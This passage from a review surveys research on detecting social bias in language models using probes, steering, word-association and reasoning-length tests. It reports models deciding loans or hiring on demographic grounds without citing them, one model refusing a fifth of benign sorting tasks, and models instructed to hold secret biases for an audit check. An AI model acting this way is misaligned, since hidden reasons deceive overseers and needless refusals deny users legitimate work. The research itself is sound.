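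The associations extend to hobbies and possessions. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as golf, opera and minivans, by gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of item pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Chance is 50%. Results for single categories vary much more. On gender, Magistral's ordering matched people's ratings for 97.9% of occupation pairs but only 57.6% of sports pairs.

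OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check where its gender associations might come from. They searched a sample of 10 billion tokens for each occupation and sport, took about a thousand passages per item, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person in each passage. The share of women in an item's passages correlated with the probe's gender reading at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports. OLMo probably learned the associations from this text, though the researchers call the result only a correlation. Showing a cause would require changing the text and training the model again.

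### Age, and stereotypes about food and hobbies

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) covers age, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not study, along with gender, race and class. Its four age groups range from child to older adult. The researchers trained probes on short introductions such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", followed by an unfinished sentence about the user's age, and added a "no information" class for introductions that reveal nothing. In all three open models they tested, probe accuracy reached 100% before the second half of the layers.

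The simulated users then asked for advice about food, drinks and hobbies, and for jokes about their character. When a user had not stated a race but mentioned foods and other items stereotypically associated with Asians, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% for neutral items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. Stereotypes could also override a stated identity. On Llama, which was less affected than Gemma, the probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations that contained stereotypes about another gender.

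The age results show why such readings need caution. In conversations with neither a stated age nor any stereotypes, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child". A probe assigns one of its classes to every activation, even one quite unlike those it was trained on. Without the neutral conversations for comparison, a shift toward "child" after a remark about video games might have looked like a stereotype.

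### Steering and career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the models use these directions. They steered a model along a probe's direction and asked it to guess something about the user. As they steered further along the race direction, the model's guess about where the user's parents came from moved gradually between France and Nigeria. Steering along the gender direction changed its guess of the user's first name between "Luna" and "Max", and steering along the class direction changed its guess of the user's neighbourhood between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

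So the later layers respond to these directions, at least when the prompt asks for a guess about the user's identity. All three questions depend on the attribute itself. For example, it is hard to guess a first name without using gender. Steering on these questions doesn't show that the same direction affects decisions about salaries or loans.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested a more practical task, career advice. The model had to choose the better of two jobs for the user, one stereotyped as male and one as female, such as doctor and nurse. They used 200 pairs of jobs and repeated each five times. In one condition, the user stated a gender. In the other, the system prompt listed a sport that the user plays, as if the model remembered it from an earlier conversation. They chose sports that the probes had classified as male or female.

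GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the requests that stated a gender and asked for more context instead. With a sport in its memory it answered, and its advice depended on the sport:

| Model and cue | Male cue | Female cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sport in memory | 82.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-OSS, stated gender | 68.1% | 61.8% |

The paper is not entirely clear about what the percentages measure. Its text describes them as shares of male-stereotyped jobs, but the chart caption calls them shares of stereotypical recommendations, which for a female cue would mean female-stereotyped jobs. If the text is right, the gap between male and female cues is 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and only 6 for GPT-OSS. If the caption is right, a female sport led GPT-5 to male-stereotyped jobs 37.5% of the time, and the gaps are 45 points for GPT-5 and 30 for GPT-OSS. The sport substantially changes GPT-5's advice either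 way, but the evidence of stereotyping in GPT-OSS is much weaker if the text is right.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion that models act on a gender inferred from context is plausible, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation: a model may link boxing directly with physical jobs. Researchers could test this by removing the gender direction while the model gives career advice and checking whether the gap closes. Outside researchers would have to use an open model like GPT-OSS, since they can't access GPT-5's activations.

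A smaller experiment avoids some of the problem by using names instead of sports. GPT-OSS recommended a sport to users with one of ten first names. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names. Gender is the only obvious connection between a name and powerlifting, but with five names per gender, other associations of particular names could still affect the results.

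### Real conversations

Real users seldom state their race at the start of a conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They kept all of a participant's conversations on the same side of each data split, because otherwise a probe could identify a person from a favourite subject and output that person's label.

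The probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B usually beat simple baselines slightly in some of the later layers. For Gemma on the larger collection, with all groups included, F1 generally stayed below 0.3. This version of F1 counts small groups as much as large ones, which makes it a hard test. Asking a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, did not work well either. Its F1 for gender was 0.586, against 0.498 for always guessing the most common answer, and for age and ethnicity it did worse than that baseline.

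This is far below an AUC of 0.99. The models may not infer much about their users, or many conversations may contain nothing to infer it from. In about three quarters of the larger collection, participants started from a ready-made prompt, such as a request for cafés in an Indian city. No probe can read a person's age from that request if people of all ages word it the same way.

### When only some texts carry a cue

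Hai and Li worked out how much the second explanation matters. They define *purity*, α, as the fraction of texts that carry a demographic cue. Counterfactual pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" have α = 1. In ordinary text, α may be far lower.

Their model has three clusters of activations: one for texts with a cue for the first group, one for texts with a cue for the second, and one halfway between for neutral texts. The *separation* s is the distance between the two outer clusters along the best direction, in standard deviations. The probe's score therefore averages s/2 for texts with a cue for one group, −s/2 for texts with a cue for the other, and 0 for neutral texts.

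The AUC is the probability that a random text from the first group outscores one from the second. There are three cases:

- Both texts carry a cue, with probability α². Their average scores differ by s, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2. The first text wins with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
- Exactly one text carries a cue, with probability 2α(1−α). The average scores differ by only s/2, so the first text wins with probability Φ(s/(2√2)).
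- Neither text carries a cue, with probability (1−α)². The first text wins half the time.

Adding these up gives the best AUC that a probe can reach:

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

Take α = 0.3 and a very large s. Both values of Φ are then practically 1, and the sum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. The model could separate "he" from "she" without a single error, and the AUC would still stop at 0.755, because in 49% of comparisons neither text contains any information. These are values of the formula for other cases:

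| Purity α | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.581 | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.595 |

Hai and Li prove that when the neutral cluster is exactly in the middle, no classifier, however flexible, can exceed the limit given by the formula. On real activations, neural networks and other nonlinear probes usually did slightly worse than linear ones because they need more data.

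Tests of the formula covered six models, from GPT-2 and BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, with 340 counterfactual pairs each for gender, race, religion and age. With α = 1, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With α = 0.3 and 300 texts, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The probes stayed a little below the maximum of 0.755 because they had to learn the direction from few examples.

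Hai and Li estimated s once for each combination, from the counterfactual pairs, and used it to predict the AUC at nine levels of purity. The typical error was 0.015, and the largest average error for any combination was 0.048. The estimates of s ran from about 8 to 40, but above about 7 the predicted AUC hardly depends on s and is close to 0.5 + α(2−α)/2 for every model. The close match is therefore weak evidence about s. It mostly confirms the arithmetic of mixing texts that carry a cue with neutral texts, which the researchers had labeled at random.

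An AUC of 1.000 is also useless for ranking models, because a gender separation of 8 in Qwen and an age separation of 40 in GPT-2 XL both produce it. Hai and Li suggest comparing the separation, s, instead, but s depends heavily on wording. In all six models, s was smallest for gender, larger for race and largest for age. After another language model paraphrased the sentences, s fell by about half or more in the three models they retested, and it was larger for race than for age. The original order probably reflects the difference between the words "young" and "elderly" more than any bias about age.

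The neutral texts had no gendered words, but some mentioned gender-stereotyped occupations, so they were not truly neutral. A gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit cues separated male-stereotyped from female-stereotyped occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, which agrees with the occupation results of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. A probe trained directly on these sentences reached 1.000, but there were only 16 occupations, and it may have memorised them.

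This leak matters because the formula assumes that neutral texts carry no information about the group. When Hai and Li gave the neutral texts labels that matched the occupational stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC at low purity levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. In natural text, where more nurses are women than men, counting explicit cues will therefore underestimate how much information a probe has.

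### Unbiased or underpowered

Suppose a probe run on ordinary text gets an AUC of 0.55, not significantly above chance. The model may not encode the attribute, or the test may be *underpowered*, meaning it had little chance of detecting the attribute even if the model encoded it perfectly.

Interpreting an AUC requires knowing how much it varies by chance. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on n test texts, half from each group, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts the standard deviation is 0.058, and a result has to exceed 0.595 to be significant at the 5% level. If 5% of the texts carry a cue and the model separates the groups perfectly in those texts, the best possible AUC is 0.549. The audit would then detect the attribute about one time in five, and the other four times the auditor might report that the model is unbiased.

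For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the requirement is

best AUC − 0.5 ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) ÷ √(3n)

The two numbers on the right come from the normal distribution, the first for the 5% level and the second for the 80% chance. For a given n, the smallest α that satisfies the condition is the *detection threshold*. Hai and Li give a short formula for it in their abstract:

α* ≈ 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (s√n)

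This version is easy to misuse. It comes from replacing the full AUC formula with its approximation for small s, where the AUC rises in proportion to s. The measured values of s were 8 or more, where the AUC has stopped rising. The short formula continues to promise that doubling s halves the purity one needs, and so it asks for far too few texts. For s = 10, the two calculations give:

| Share of texts with a cue | Texts needed, full formula | Texts needed, short formula |
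|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32 | 3 |
| 10% | 229 | 26 |
| 5% | 868 | 104 |
| 2% | about 5,300 | about 650 |

With 26 texts and a purity of 10%, only two or three texts would contain a cue, and even a large separation between the groups could not make up for that. Hai and Li do point out elsewhere that the threshold no longer depends on s when s is large, and their advice to auditors uses the full formula.

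Even the full formula is optimistic, because it counts only test texts and assumes the probe has already found the best direction. In simulations, trained probes needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theoretical threshold. Cross-validation also makes chance results more variable, and Hai and Li's correction for this roughly doubles the number of texts needed.

An auditor can often avoid the problem by searching the collection for explicit cues, such as "she" or "elderly", and testing only the texts that contain them. This brings α close to 1, but it is harder to do for indirect cues such as dialect.

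A negative result with plenty of texts would suggest that the model doesn't encode the attribute linearly. The model might still treat people differently, perhaps based on a cue the probe wasn't trained to read, so even this result wouldn't justify calling the model unbiased.

### Curved representations

A linear probe can also fail because it measures distance in a straight line, while activations may lie on a curved surface. Two cities on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 km apart along the ground but only about 12,700 km apart through the centre. Two groups of activations could likewise be far apart along a curved surface but fairly close in a straight line.

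Hai and Li calculate the effect for a sphere. The *curvature* κ is 1 divided by the square of the radius, so no two points can be further apart in a straight line than the diameter, 2/√κ. If activations in each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ along that line, this sets a ceiling:

AUC ≤ Φ(√2 ÷ (σ√κ))

With σ = 1, a sphere of radius 1 has κ = 1 and a ceiling of Φ(1.41) = 0.92, while a sphere of radius ½ has κ = 4 and a ceiling of Φ(0.71) = 0.76. On simulated spheres, the AUC matched the underlying formula to within 0.013.

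For language models, the ceiling is mostly a theoretical possibility. Hai and Li never estimated σ on real activations, and their curvature estimates had errors of up to 28% even on simulated data. The probes also reached an AUC of 1.000 on all the counterfactual pairs, so curvature was not limiting them there. When a probe for gender or age does badly on real text, the more likely reason is that the text contains too few cues.

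### Why a perfect probe is not evidence of bias

A model needs to encode gender in its activations to write ordinary English. For example, it has to predict that "her" is more likely than "his" after "Emily picked up". Encoding age is just as useful when a user asks about the dose of a medicine. A probe that separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" with an AUC of 1 shows only that the model's activations distinguish "he" from "she". Hai and Li call their method bias detection but accept that it provides evidence about representations, not about harm.

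A model can encode information without using it. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "we", and the other was more direct. They also asked the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name.

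On Llama-3.2-3B, a probe at the best layer identified the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or wording of the responses. Requests in the style associated with women, however, got simpler and less formal drafts, and a probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy.

The comparison is imperfect because the paper's results on responses come from GPT-4 unless otherwise noted, while the probes read Llama's activations. GPT-4 might encode names more or less strongly than Llama does. The style result also suggests that an audit that probes only for names could miss some bias. Women who write in this style could get plainer cover letters than men even if the gender of their names has no influence on the model.

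## Internal measures compared with what the model says and decides

Many researchers look inside a model because they suspect that an internal measure can find bias where the model's answers show none. They also suspect that the measure predicts biased answers, perhaps in situations nobody has tested yet. This second claim matters more in practice, because a difference in activations that never changes an answer harms nobody.

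To test either claim, researchers have to measure both the activations and the outputs of the same model. If the output test is weak, almost any internal measure will seem to reveal hidden bias.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

OpenAI's GPT-4 does well on BBQ. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions. They then tried something less direct. Their prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two labels after each. In one example, the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were fourteen school subjects. GPT-4 gave each label seven subjects. Five of the seven for "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences, so the score is

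bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word fits the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, including one about age.

GPT-4 also made related decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. A one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The test favored finding a link, because GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its word list was still in the context when it made the decision.

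The word test and the decision test both measure outputs. To compare them with an internal measure, Bai and colleagues needed word vectors, but GPT-4's are not public, so they calculated WEAT scores from two separate OpenAI embedding models as stand-ins. These scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the word-association scores and predicted decisions less well. On an open Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, where they could use the model's own activations, the word associations again predicted decisions better. Geometric scores from the middle layers agreed best with the model's answers, a detail that only the activations could provide. But Bai and colleagues had found the bias that BBQ missed by asking a better question, without any access to the model's internals.

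Later studies using the same kind of test found similar results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but tended to pair negative words with "transgender" in the word test. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that stronger word associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions across ten models.

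### An expertise score from activations

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, made the comparison with activations from the start. They asked whether a user's gender, race or income changes how much expertise the model attributes to the user internally, even when its answers stay the same. The method has three steps:

1. They wrote one set of expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and one set of novice sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of them mentions a profession. The difference in means between the two sets at one layer is the expertise vector e.
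2. The model reads a work question followed by a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The *expertise score* E is the projection of the activation at the last token onto e, after rescaling e to length 1.
3. The model answers, and the *reading level* L of the answer serves as the output measure. People tend to use simpler language with listeners who they think know less, and Fuentes and Mueller expected the same of a model.

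L is the average of two standard readability formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 0.1579 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.0496 × words per sentence

Suppose an answer has 5 sentences, 100 words, 150 syllables and 20 unfamiliar words. The two formulas give 9.91 and 4.15, so L is 7.03. On documents that teachers' editors had rewritten for English learners at three levels, L averaged 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7, so it can detect fairly modest differences. But the answers in this experiment stopped after 100 tokens, so L often measures only the opening paragraph.

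The study covered the instruction-tuned versions of three small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions, ranging from apprentice to veteran level, for each of 20 occupations. Each model answered every question five times for each demographic group.

Before comparing groups, Fuentes and Mueller checked that the vector affects the model's answers. Adding it at a middle layer raised the reading level of the answers and subtracting it lowered it, by amounts that varied with the occupation. They also found that E was higher for nearly all occupations when the user's job matched the question, for example when a developer rather than a nurse asked about code.

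The steering result is weaker because the paper describes no comparison with a random direction. The steering was also very strong, since the paper's formula for positive steering adds five times the difference between the expert and novice averages. If the word "woman" shifts an activation by a small fraction of that difference, the steering test gives little evidence about whether such a small shift affects the answer.

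### Which measure differs by race and gender?

The paper mainly concludes that E varies with race and gender while L mostly does not. For example, Gemma 2 2B had higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores for White men when the results were broken down by both race and gender. This pattern doesn't easily fit the usual stereotype about competence. Income was the exception because it also affected L, and low-income users got simpler answers.

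But the caption of the chart that shows these results reports no significant differences between gender and race groups. The paper contains a similar conflict about a second task, hiring:

| Statement | Where | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| E responds to race and gender, L largely doesn't | Main text | Questions | E and L |
| No significant differences between gender and race groups | Chart caption | Questions | Not stated |
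| Internal signals that influence hiring differ between groups | Main text | Hiring | E |
| No significant differences between groups | Appendix | Hiring | E and hiring rate |

The chart shows both measures, so for the question task the caption could refer to L alone, which would make it agree with the text. This interpretation doesn't fully fit, because the appendix also reports a small but consistent tendency toward higher reading levels for Asian users. If the caption refers to both measures, it contradicts the main conclusion. The paper describes and plots the group differences in E for this task, but gives no table of averages or tests that would show which interpretation is correct.

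Even a clear difference in E would need a control. Fuentes and Mueller compute E at the full stop at the end of the remark, in some prompts directly after the word "woman" or "man". Activations for the two groups are therefore bound to differ, and so will their projections onto almost any direction, at least slightly. With 2,000 questions per group, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. It would be useful to compare the gap between men and women along e with the gap along random directions, or along a direction for something unrelated, such as the weather. If the gap along e were no larger, it would be evidence that the model encodes gender, but not that it associates gender with competence.

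### Hiring rates under steering

For the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller used 111 résumés for an IT job, each under four names that suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to hiring the candidate. They steered with the general vector e and with a second vector, which they built from résumés that did or did not suit the advertised job. These are the hiring rates:

| Model | Vector | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
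|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | General | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hiring | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Hiring | 71.4% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hiring | 2.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

The general vector clearly has some influence on hiring, although steering Gemma 2 9B upward changed nothing. The results for the hiring vector are partly circular because Fuentes and Mueller chose the layer and token position where it most increased "Yes" relative to "No" on 20 prompts from the same set of IT résumés.

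Steering can change a model's decisions even when ordinary differences in the score do not predict them. On Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, yet steering the score upward raised the hiring rate. On Gemma 2 9B, accepted candidates scored only 0.37 higher (67.46 against 67.09).

The group averages in the appendix do not support the claim of hidden bias in hiring. On Gemma 2 9B, the four groups' scores on the general vector ranged from 67.01 to 67.28. On the hiring vector, Black names averaged about 15.97 and White names about 15.44, a difference the paper reports as not significant. The hiring rate was 78.4% for both. A significant difference in scores alongside equal hiring rates would suggest a latent bias with no visible effect.

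The hiring rates are no better as evidence that the outputs are fair. A gap of 4 percentage points among 111 résumés amounts to four or five changed decisions. Even if five decisions changed, all in favour of the same group, an exact test for paired data would give p = 0.06, just short of significance. So this experiment can't distinguish a model that treats the groups equally from one with a moderate bias.

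### First names and predicted occupations

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison for gender. They used nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they planned to study names. They averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, then extracted a gender direction with principal component analysis.

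The test used 470 first names for which the share of women among people with that name is known. A classifier given only a name's projection onto the direction predicted the name's usual gender with 68% to 81% accuracy in four open models. In three of them, it did about as well as or better than a classifier given the whole activation. With random directions, accuracy was 47% to 56%.

A name's projection onto the direction also depends on context. Describing someone called Jody as a nurse moved the name's projection toward the female side, while describing them as a comedian moved it toward the male side. In most of the models, context affected strongly gendered names less than ambiguous ones.

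To test the models' outputs, An and colleagues used real biographies from which the dataset's makers had removed names and gendered pronouns. The researchers put each of the 470 names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked for the person's occupation, which took more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Given the same biography of a religious sports writer, Llama 3.1 8B answered "pastor" for Luis and Logan but "journalist" for Alejandra and Khadijah.

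They summarised each occupation with two numbers. The *bias coefficient* is the correlation between the share of women with a name and how often the model names the right occupation for that name. The *internal coefficient* is the rank correlation between the name's projection and the probability that the model gives to the right occupation. Here are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
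|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Paralegal | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Surgeon | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.61 on Llama, 0.76 on Mistral 7B, 0.86 on OLMo 7B and 0.90 on Phi-3.5-mini. Despite these correlations, the internal coefficient fails as a detector for individual occupations. An auditor using it alone would have missed the bias about nurses and paralegals, reported a nonexistent bias about professors, and got the sign wrong for surgeons.

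The overall agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the internal coefficient is calculated partly from an output, the probability of the right occupation, which is closely related to how often the model gets the answer right. The only internal part is the name's projection, which replaces the share of women, so the two coefficients should agree whenever the projection tracks the gender of names reasonably well. An auditor also has to run all the biographies to calculate the internal coefficient, so it can't give advance warning of a biased output.

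Even for the gender of a name, asking the model worked better than measuring its activations. When the prompt asked about a name's gender, the probability of "female" correlated with the real share of women at 0.78 to 0.91. The projection of the activations onto the gender direction correlated with that share at only 0.40 to 0.68. In this study, internal access was mainly useful for a partial explanation, which is that names further toward the male side of the direction made "pastor" more likely.

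An and colleagues conclude that detecting bias reliably this way is still hard. They cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who mostly found no positive correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications. The newer correlations are higher, probably because both measurements use the same names and occupations.

### Counting reasoning tokens

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text is another possible sign of bias, and for many commercial models it is available without access to activations. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) uses this length to build a version of the Implicit Association Test.

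Lee and Lai counted the *reasoning tokens* that a model writes before its answer, instead of measuring sorting speed as in tests of people. In one condition, the prompt tells the model to put men under "career" and women under "family". The other condition reverses the rule. The model then sorts a single name. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 reasoning tokens to put "Steve" under "career" and 192 to put the same name under "family". Each of the five models sorted the words from ten such tests, with 20 wordings of the prompt.

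OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. Its effects were significant in nine of the ten tests, with sizes of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects, of 0.12 to 0.72 standard deviations, in eight tests. All five models used more tokens to pair old people with pleasant words and young people with unpleasant ones than to do the reverse. This is one of the few comparisons in which age gives a more consistent result than gender or race.

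Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on all the gender and race tests. For example, it used about 67 fewer tokens when the rule assigned men to family and women to career. It discussed bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning was available, and often named the Implicit Association Test. It also refused 21% of all requests. Of those refusals, 84% were in the stereotypical condition, while 85% of o3-mini's were in the counter-stereotypical one. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because refusals tend to be long.

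Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, an interview on the website Rorotoko, argues that token counts help show what happens between the prompt and the output. The counts provide more information than the final answer, which follows the rule in both conditions. But the same models also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them. An unusual rule may take longer to check, whether or not it concerns a social group. A higher token count for pairing "Steve" with "family" is therefore evidence of an association, but it doesn't indicate whom the model would hire.

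The Claude results are also hard to interpret because the same token count can come from an association or from caution about a sensitive topic. Lee and Lai found that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the differences in length. With an open model, researchers could remove the gender direction while the model sorts the names. If the extra tokens disappeared, that would suggest the association had caused them.

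### Biases that models do not mention

Reasoning text can also be misleading because a model may leave out what changed its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for such cases that uses only prompts and responses. One language model reads about 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. Another rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The model under study decides on both, and the search keeps an attribute if it meets two conditions:

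- The decisions that change favour one version significantly more often than the other, after a correction for the number of attributes tested.
- The model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other despite the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 90 more approvals.

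Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points. The search also found factors nobody had specified in advance, such as a formal writing style in loan applications. It found no age bias that met both conditions.

The hiring test used 1,336 résumés, twelve times as many as the one in Fuentes and Mueller's study, which was enough to detect gaps of 3 to 5 points. The models and prompts were different, so this doesn't prove that Gemma 2 or Llama 3 has such a gap. But "no significant difference" among 111 résumés is weak evidence that a bias exists only inside the model and doesn't affect its decisions.

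As a check, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes, either openly or in secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It can still miss a bias for other reasons. The language model that suggests attributes may not think of the right one, or the rewritten versions may differ in more than the intended attribute. (An automatic check for this second problem removed 42% of the suggestions.)

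A model can also go unflagged because it mentions race. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The search therefore excluded many attributes without establishing whether they affected Grok's decisions, so the absence of a flag is not evidence that Grok is fair.

In this kind of audit, internal access is most useful after the search has found something. Researchers could then test whether the sentence about religion affects the model through a general direction for minority groups or through something else in its wording. A probe could also suggest attributes that the language model overlooked, but someone has to think of each attribute first, because a probe needs labelled examples.

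### Gender bias during chain-of-thought reasoning

In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the user asks an ordinary model to reason in writing before it answers, often just by adding "Let's think step by step". This might reduce bias by letting the model work out that a question has no answer. The evidence from outputs is mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found that reasoning cut word-association bias by up to 91% in some settings, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

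Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, measured both answers and activations. They gave five open models gender questions from four datasets, with three options each: a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown". The last was always correct. This is the percentage of "unknown" answers without and with chain-of-thought:

| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
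|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 → 76 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 40 | 46 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 60 → 60 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 97 | 95 → 93 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 → 100 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 69 | 92 → 90 |
| QwQ 32B | 97 → 99 | 85 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 78 → 77 |

Chain-of-thought mostly helped the two models that had done worst on BBQ. For the three Qwen models, including the reasoning model QwQ, it made little difference or worsened results. Some of the good results on BBQ may come from models having memorized the benchmark, because some models answering ambiguous questions reproduced text word for word from the longer, disambiguated versions, which were not in the prompt.

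Pearman and colleagues then examined attention in the Qwen models. Each attention block has many *heads*, which draw information from different earlier tokens. For each head, they compared the attention to the stereotypical word with the attention to the anti-stereotypical one. A few clusters of heads, such as some in layers 14 to 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, attended much more to the stereotypical word when the model gave the stereotypical answer. They attended more to the anti-stereotypical word when it gave the anti-stereotypical answer, and about equally to both when it answered "unknown". Chain-of-thought made the attention more balanced overall.

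Pearman and colleagues also trained probes, here small neural networks, to predict which of the three types of answer the model would choose. The probes read activations from tokens in the reasoning, at four layers per model. Most were highly accurate, with and without chain-of-thought, even at layers where attention showed little bias. They conclude that gender bias remains in the activations and that chain-of-thought corrects it only superficially.

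The probes do not really support this conclusion. They predict the model's answer, and activations shortly before an answer usually contain information about it. A similar probe could probably predict whether a model will choose A, B or C in a geography quiz. The attention results have the same weakness, since a head may attend to the stereotypical word only because the model is about to choose it. Pearman and colleagues also acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the probes' scores. They left out the probes for Qwen2.5 32B on two datasets because the model answered "unknown" so often that a probe could score almost perfectly by always predicting that answer.

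A better test would focus on questions that the model answers with "unknown". Researchers could train a probe to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical answers, then apply it to those questions. If the probe's readings still leaned toward the stereotype, and leaned further without chain-of-thought than with it, the researchers would have found an association that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

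## Editing a direction to test whether it causes biased decisions

A measurement along an internal direction can correlate with a model's answers even if the direction doesn't affect them, so testing whether the model uses the direction requires changing the activation itself. Swapping the name in the prompt is not enough, because a name also suggests age, class and religion, and the model could be using any of them.

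The relevant outcome is the gap between groups, because many directions can change the overall hiring rate. Fuentes and Mueller steered along an expertise vector, but they also changed hiring rates significantly with vectors for adaptability and collaboration. They found no significant race or gender gap for the steering to explain.

### What a sound test needs

An edit can close a gap by accident. A model that rejects everyone after a clumsy edit treats all groups equally. Researchers can guard against this with four checks:

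- a control edit of equal size along a random direction, which should leave the gap alone
- several doses, because a larger shift should have a larger effect
- prompts unlike the ones that produced the direction
- tests of unrelated abilities, which the edit should not harm

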